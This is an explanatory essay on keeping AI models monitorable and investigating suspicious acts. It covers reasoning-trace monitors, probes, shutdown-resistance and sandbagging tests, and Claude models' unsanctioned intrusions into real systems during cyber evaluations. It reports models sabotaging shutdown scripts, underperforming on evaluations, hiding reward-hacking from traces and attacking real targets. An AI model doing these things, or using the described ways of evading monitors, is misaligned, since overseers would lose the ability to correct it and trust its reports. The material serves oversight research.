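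Researchers at OpenAI demonstrated both points in March 2025. They looked for *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score by a shortcut, such as making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. A weaker model, GPT-4o, read a stronger model's reasoning traces and caught far more of these shortcuts than a monitor that saw only the stronger model's actions and output. The researchers then penalised traces that revealed a shortcut during training. A little of this training improved the model's behaviour, but after more of it the model still took shortcuts and no longer mentioned them in its traces.

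As with Friday's solitaire, the penalty cannot deter a shortcut that leaves no sign. Suppose an honest solution earns 5 points on average, a shortcut earns 10, and a penalty of 6 points applies if the model's output mentions the shortcut. The shortcut then earns only 4 points if the output mentions it, but still earns 10 if it doesn't.

Google later did this by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was also applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's safety report on the model. Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning traces, which on their own would have suggested that cheating had fallen by more than half. But signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that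 the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

This was one small run that was not part of any production model. But in a comparable run after Google had removed the mistake, mentions of the shortcuts stayed about as frequent throughout, which is good evidence that the penalty stopped them in the earlier run.

The change makes a clean trace much less reassuring. Suppose, for illustration, that a model takes a shortcut in 20% of its solutions and that the traces of honest solutions never mention one. If traces leave out 11.2% of shortcuts, a clean trace lowers the probability of a shortcut from 20% to 2.7%. If they leave out 36.4%, the probability falls only to 8.3%.

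### Reasoning that models no longer write down

Avoiding such penalties does not protect the trace if models stop needing it. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, examined how well models reason without writing anything down and how well they can control what their traces contain. Models improved at unwritten reasoning as their *perplexity* fell. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text:

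$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Lowering perplexity is the main purpose of the first stage of training, so the ordinary way of improving a model also makes its trace less necessary. draganover (2026) collects further evidence for this link in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* and wants every leading developer to publish its own figures.

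Some design changes also weaken the argument that long reasoning must pass through text. draganover mentions reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped model, which passes its data through the same layers several times. A looped model can do more steps in a row before it has to write anything.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested how well models could solve mathematics problems without writing any working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The earlier models in the comparison only managed problems estimated to take such a student about 6 minutes.

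An outside group got a similar result on a wider range of tasks. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that, without writing out its reasoning, the model probably succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person 15 to 40 minutes. The group's median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, had been that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

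A model that can reason silently does not always do so, and Wang and colleagues call both of their measures imperfect proxies for how easily a monitor can catch a model. But direct evidence supports the same conclusion. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra, quoted by the technology news site The Stack, reports a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use the model's trace. Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI, said the company's safety strategy had no good substitute for reading traces.

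Models are also gaining control over what they write in their traces. In March 2026, OpenAI found that leading models were surprisingly bad at following instructions about the content of their traces, and took this as a good sign. By December, AISI had found that recent models were better at leaving out specified content, but still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. These tests used explicit instructions, so they do not show how often models do this in ordinary use. AISI also found that recent models more often got past monitors that saw only their actions.

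In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the full report on AISI's tests, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly when misconduct is hard to disguise or takes a lot of reasoning.

Even reasoning that a model has to write down may not reveal what the monitor needs to know. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) tested this by altering reasoning traces in four openly available models, and found failures at three levels of dependence on the text. Similarly, an accountant may need a page of arithmetic to reach a total, and the page may show every step without showing why the accountant left out an invoice.

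Some evidence suggests that developers can repair traces. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a training method that encourages a model to keep as much information as possible about its output in its trace. The method restored much of the usefulness of traces that had become less informative, including in some models that had been under pressure from a monitor. In models with undamaged traces, it made safety-related behaviour easier to predict. Unlike Google's accidental penalty, this method gives the model no reason to avoid a particular topic. But it mainly addresses traces that lack information, and a model that deliberately controlled its trace would be a harder case.

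### Looking inside the model

If the reasoning is not in the text, a monitor can look for it in the model's internal activity. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, often thousands of them, called *activations*. The simplest tool for reading them is a *linear probe*. It multiplies each activation $h_j$ by a weight $w_j$ and raises an alert if the total exceeds a threshold $c$:

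$$w_1h_1+w_2h_2+\dots+w_mh_m>c$$

Researchers choose the probe's weights using examples where they know the answer, such as honest and dishonest statements. The probe gives a signal that does not depend on what the model writes.

When a model that was given a hint answers correctly, the answer reveals very little about whether the model solved the problem or relied on the hint. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) studies this case, using mathematics problems and general questions to compare models that write out their reasoning with models that reason in internal numerical states. A monitor's ability to detect reliance on the hint depended less on the kind of model than on the task and on how much of the model's internals the monitor could see. This result is encouraging, but relying on a hint is much simpler than most of the conduct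 that worries developers.

It is less clear how far to trust these methods. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), an AISI report based partly on interviews with 25 experts, describes them as a promising backstop that is not yet mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere. Developers have started using simple probes in some products, but more advanced methods remain experimental. In AISI's work on sandbagging, probes did well at first but worse on larger models and harder tasks.

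A probe learns whatever separates its honest examples from its dishonest ones, so if the dishonest statements are mostly about crime, it may detect the topic of crime instead of dishonesty. Researchers can check for this with new examples, but they have few cases of models that deceived people for reasons of their own, so they mostly use models that someone instructed or trained to deceive. Further training may also change how a model represents a concept, and an old probe would then detect the wrong pattern. Taylor and colleagues note that problems a model is not aware of are usually much harder to find, such as an isolated hidden trigger or, as an extreme example, ARC's tampering predictor.

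Base rates are another problem when misconduct is rare, because even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alerts. Suppose a model takes a million actions, of which 100 are harmful, and a probe detects 99% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It will raise about 10,100 alerts, of which only 99 will be correct. An alert alone is therefore far too weak to establish wrongdoing in any one case, but the probe lets the monitor find almost all the harmful actions by examining about 1% of the total.

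A probe and a trace reader together can catch more harmful actions than either alone, as long as they miss different ones. If each misses 20% of harmful actions independently, 4% escape both, compared with 20% if they miss the same actions. Taylor, who led the AISI report, wants more research on which methods are likely to fail together.

Training can ruin a probe the same way it ruined Google's traces. A developer who penalises a model whenever a probe raises an alert may teach it to do the same thing with activations that the probe doesn't detect. *Loss of Oversight* therefore recommends keeping the most informative and fragile sources of evidence out of training, and choosing ones that are unlikely to fail for the same reasons as those used in training.

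## Investigating ambiguous acts by AI systems

A probe or a trace reader can pick out a suspicious action, but someone then has to work out why the model took it. In a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Gerson and Aditya imagine a developer that catches a model adding a security hole to the code that monitors it. If the model was confused, or thought someone had asked for the change, clearer instructions may be enough. If it was trying to weaken the monitoring, it will probably try again somewhere else.

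### Changing one thing and running it again

Investigators can often find out what an AI model would have done in a different situation, which the auditors with the wiped drive could not do for the worker. If the developer has kept a full record of what the model read and wrote, it can restart the model hundreds of times from any point in that record, with one detail changed and no memory of the first run. A person who went through the same events again would remember the first time and know that an investigation was under way.

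The investigators first list the explanations that would account for the act. They then look for a change to the situation that would affect the model's behaviour differently under each explanation, make the change, and compare the results with reruns in which nothing has changed. Suppose a model that is working through some maths problems disables a script that would shut it down. The predictions might look like this:

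| Explanation | Instructions give shutdown clear priority | Shutdown comes after the last problem |
|---|---|---|
| Confusion about which instruction matters more | Resistance stops | Resistance stops |
| A strong drive to finish tasks | Resistance continues | Resistance stops |
| A strong drive to survive | Resistance continues | Resistance continues |

Each explanation has a different row, so the two changes together can separate all three.

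Reruns can provide very strong evidence. Suppose investigators clarify the instructions and the model then accepts shutdown in all ten reruns. A confused model would almost always do that. If a model with a drive to survive would resist half the time, its chance of accepting all ten times is 1 in 1,024, so the likelihood ratio is about 1,000 in favour of confusion. But a model that wanted to survive and recognised the rerun as a test might also accept every time, and the ratio would then be close to 1.

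An edit can also change more than the investigators intended. If the model originally used live websites or other people's computers, the investigators usually have to simulate the replies, which gives the model more chances to detect that something is artificial.

### Two suspicions that weakened

The shutdown example comes from tests by Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems. Leading models sometimes disabled the shutdown script, which looked like self-preservation. Gerson and Aditya recount that the instructions had not made clear whether finishing the task or allowing the shutdown took priority. When investigators explicitly gave shutdown priority, the models stopped resisting, even if they had learned that they would be wiped and replaced.

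This is good evidence against a drive to survive that overrides clear instructions, at least in the models the investigators reran. It doesn't rule out a weaker preference that affects a model's behaviour only when its instructions leave the matter open.

Palisade's later tests make the benign explanation look less complete. *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, in some cases up to 97% of the time, despite explicit instructions not to interfere with it. How often they resisted depended heavily on the wording and position of the instruction. These results are compatible with the earlier ones, because telling a model not to interfere is not quite the same as telling it that shutdown matters more than the task. But the need for such careful wording is a practical problem whether or not the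 models have any wish to survive.

The second case concerns sandbagging. Gerson and Aditya told models they were being evaluated for deployment and gave them a file with the rule that any model scoring above 50% in arithmetic would not be deployed and would have some of its abilities removed. DeepSeek's R1 could score nearly 100%, but scored 50% or less in about 60% of runs, which looked like self-protection.

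R1's reasoning traces suggested a different explanation. The model often quoted a sentence in its instructions about wanting to determine whether it could be deployed, combined this with the rule in the file, and concluded that the user wanted a low score. After Gerson and Aditya removed the sentence and rewrote the file, underperformance fell from 60.5% to 4.2% in R1 and from 31.6% to 0% in OpenAI's o3. The 4.2% was close to how often R1 scored that badly when it had every reason to do well.

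Confusion was very probably the main cause of the low scores. Gerson and Aditya conclude that it fully explains them, but besides clarifying what the user wanted, their edits made the file longer and moved the penalty for high scores to a less prominent place. In one version, a comment above the penalty included an instruction to ignore it. A model that would otherwise have responded to the penalty might therefore have overlooked it or treated it as irrelevant. A cleaner test would leave the penalty where it was and add a sentence stating that the user wants the highest possible score.

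Both cases came from artificial tests. Gerson and Aditya built more than 20 such settings and found that current models seldom misbehave consistently without some contrivance, and the contrivance often provides the innocent explanation. So although suspicious behaviour in tests often turns out to be confusion, this is only weak evidence that the next real incident will also be confusion.

### Anthropic changes its assessment

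Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests. Each test asked a model to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target and told it that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access. Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs the test). In its view, the models had believed, arguably reasonably, that the real systems they found were part of a simulation.

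Anthropic's main evidence for that belief was that the models had repeatedly written it in their reasoning traces. By 9 September, Anthropic had rerun the models from edited records and changed its assessment. It now judged the conduct misaligned, and admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what they said. The two faults it described were recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it carry on.

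The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5. Early in its run, the model wrote that if it was on the real internet, its plan would be a real attack and not acceptable. It then convinced itself that it was not on the real internet. The next table compares what we would expect to see after an honest mistake with what Anthropic found.

| Change | If the model was honestly mistaken | Result |
|---|---|---|
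| Show fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own | They read it much as the original did | Copies judged 79% of it to be from real systems; the original clearly did so for 1% |
| Add evidence that the internet is real, just before the model commits to its plan | It goes ahead less often | It said the target might be real in 88% of reruns instead of 11%, but went ahead about as often |
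| Tell the model that its answer is private | Its answers stay the same | It admitted possible harm 27% of the time instead of 13% |
| State outright that the connection is live | It stops | It always abandoned its original route, but in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated one |

The first comparison exaggerates the bias, because only the original had been told that there was no internet access, which was a good reason to expect a simulation. But enough contrary evidence would outweigh that reason. Suppose the instruction made a simulation 100 times as likely as not. Four independent signs, each four times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, would together favor the real internet by 256 to 1, making it more likely than a simulation. The original run lasted more than 1,800 actions and produced far more than four signs.

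The second result is the strongest evidence against the July account. If a false belief had caused the conduct, weakening the belief should have changed the conduct, but it had no clear effect. The last row shows that the model's beliefs still mattered to some extent, since it would not follow its original route when it had no room for doubt.

The model's answers to questions also shifted suspiciously. When Anthropic paused the record shortly after the model committed to its plan and questioned it, the model acknowledged in about 88% of answers that it might affect real systems. Fewer than 200 actions later, it did so in only about 15%, although evidence for that possibility had been accumulating. When the model admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back its actions only 7% of the time.

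A further experiment suggests that the model kept going partly because it was already under way. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since reading it.

Anthropic also looked at the model's internal activity. In 19% of the actions where the model called its surroundings simulated, one tool's readings suggested that the surroundings were real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tool's readings are sometimes fabricated.

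#### The other models

Reruns also undermined the most reassuring part of the July account, in which an internal research model recognised that its target was a real company and stopped on its own. Anthropic had taken this as a hopeful sign about newer models. But when Anthropic restarted the model from the same point, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. If its chance of stopping were the same in each later block of ten actions, and independent of the other blocks, it would have had about a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions. Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent, and if they aren't, the model might have carried on indefinitely.

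Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It knew that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was taking part in the exercise. Adding more evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, and the model still acted against the company in about two-thirds of reruns. A notice that access was not permitted cut this to 23%, and a direct note from the operator cut it to zero. Investigators who looked only at whether the model thought its surroundings were real would have missed this explanation.

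A later search found a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model had accidentally made its own task impossible and tried to give up, but a fault in the harness prevented it. It tried to give up seven more times during the run. Anthropic considers this incident less worrying, though the model still broke into someone else's system.

In these four incidents, Anthropic found no attempt to conceal anything, no coordination with other models and no goal beyond the assigned task. The conduct therefore looks more like recklessness, or in Mythos 5's case wilful blindness, than intent to harm. But a model's bad reasoning can mislead a monitor even when the model isn't trying to. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the claim in the reasoning trace that nothing was real. When Anthropic removed the trace and showed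 the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, it flagged about half.

### Reenactments

A model restarted halfway through a record may go on misbehaving partly because it inherits everything it has already done. Anthropic therefore also built simulated versions of the incidents that ran from the beginning. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models.

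The gap between Mythos 5 and the newer models is large enough to take seriously, but the percentages themselves are much less meaningful. The AI system that ran the simulation was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often real tasks create similar conditions. A more basic difficulty is that in every run with severe harm, the model had correctly stated that at least some of its surroundings were fake. A model that would never harm a real person might behave the same way.

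The UK's AI Security Institute had the same difficulty when it investigated a separate incident in its own tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, which affected real people and organisations. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined the worst case, in which the model tried to attack people unconnected to the test.

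On long tasks, software periodically condenses a model's work into a summary, and the model continues from that. The researchers added up to 16 statements to the last summary before the attack, indicating that the target was a real person outside the exercise. They then either let the model continue, with simulated tools, or asked it about the situation.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every run. When the summary also contained a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%, and such an instruction would normally come from a developer or user, not a summary. Even so, lack of information can't explain the attacks in runs where the same summary led the model to answer correctly when asked.

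Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would cause real harm. But when the researchers asked only whether the target was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions. The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack, but it also showed more awareness that it might be in an alignment test, so its good behaviour is hard to interpret. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment because it recognised the simulation too often.

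Järviniemi and colleagues also looked at how the models justified their conclusions. Mythos 5, for example, noticed that the target's project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, and inferred that the target was itself an AI. But people who use such assistants have the same files, so the file was no evidence either way. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification. All of them favoured the conclusion that the target was simulated, which would be unlikely if the mistakes were random.

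A model's errors can all favor the same conclusion even if it has no wish to continue. Much of the models' training takes place in simulations, and Anthropic suggests they may have learned to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. This might explain the false belief that they were in a simulation, but it wouldn't explain why Mythos 5 attacked when its own answers were correct.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behaviour as important evidence even if the model says it is in a simulation. The incidents are the best argument for this, because the models said they were in a simulation when they were not. A developer that excused harmful acts whenever a model called its surroundings fake would have excused the real intrusions too.

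The investigation into the cause also pointed to a possible remedy, which is to train models with more exercises that reward them for accepting that a task is impossible. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5 and released the one without certain exercises of this kind. It is now reasonably confident that leaving them out was a mistake. In simulated tests, the released model's reasoning averaged about 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased, compared with about 2.8 for a version trained with more of these exercises.

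### Who does the investigating

Anthropic made the models, chose the tests and wrote both assessments. It has a commercial interest in what they conclude, although the second assessment was less favourable to it than the first. In September it signed an agreement for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, to investigate all four incidents. METR was to have wide access to records, and Anthropic's staff could share confidential information with it. The agreement initially ran for eight weeks and could be extended. AISI is also sharing the records of its incident with METR. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published findings on either set of incidents.

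METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concerns a different intrusion, by OpenAI's models. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relies only on the report itself, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication.

For a full investigation, METR wants independent investigators to be able to run the models themselves and reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, read complete records, and interview staff, according to the technology news site The Decoder. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months. Outsiders who could read Mythos 5's statements about a simulation but not rerun the models could not have tested whether those statements explained its conduct.

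### Incidents known only from public reports

Researchers who collect public reports of AI incidents often have only a user's description or a few screenshots, and seldom the reasoning trace and the files needed for a rerun. One cautious way to classify such reports is to count each incident as a malfunction unless there is positive evidence of *scheming*, which means knowingly working against the developer or user while hiding it. A reasoning trace in which the model plans to mislead someone would be such evidence.

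This rule is reasonable because software fails constantly, innocent explanations have often turned out to be right, and a few sensational false alarms could make people ignore a real one. But it gives only a minimum count of scheming, because a competent schemer will choose acts that look like mistakes and keep its plans out of its trace.

The count can also misrepresent the trend. Suppose there are 50 cases of scheming in one year and 40% leave an explicit sign, so researchers count 20. The next year there are 100 cases, but models have become better at controlling their traces and only 15% leave a sign. Researchers then count 15, a quarter fewer than the year before, although scheming has doubled.

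The Mythos 5 incident also doesn't fit well under either scheming or malfunction. Anthropic found no concealment, so the rule would classify the incident as a malfunction, alongside a case where a model deletes a folder because it misread the name. Researchers could reduce this problem by adding a category for reckless conduct and another for cases that the evidence can't settle.

### Auditing known saboteurs

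Nobody knows the right answers for real incidents, but developers can measure how often an investigation reaches the right verdict by testing it on models they have deliberately made bad. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that an audit of five models correctly identified the three that were sabotaging their work and cleared the two benign ones. Tossing a coin for each model would get all five right only 1 time in 32.

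The result is better than in AISI's sandbagging game, where investigators at first classified only one model in five correctly. But two benign models are too few to show that false alarms are rare, because an auditor who wrongly accused half of all benign models would still clear both a quarter of the time.

More importantly, nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide. Catching them therefore does not show that the same methods would catch a model that behaved well whenever it suspected an audit, though an audit that missed them would have been useless against a more careful model.
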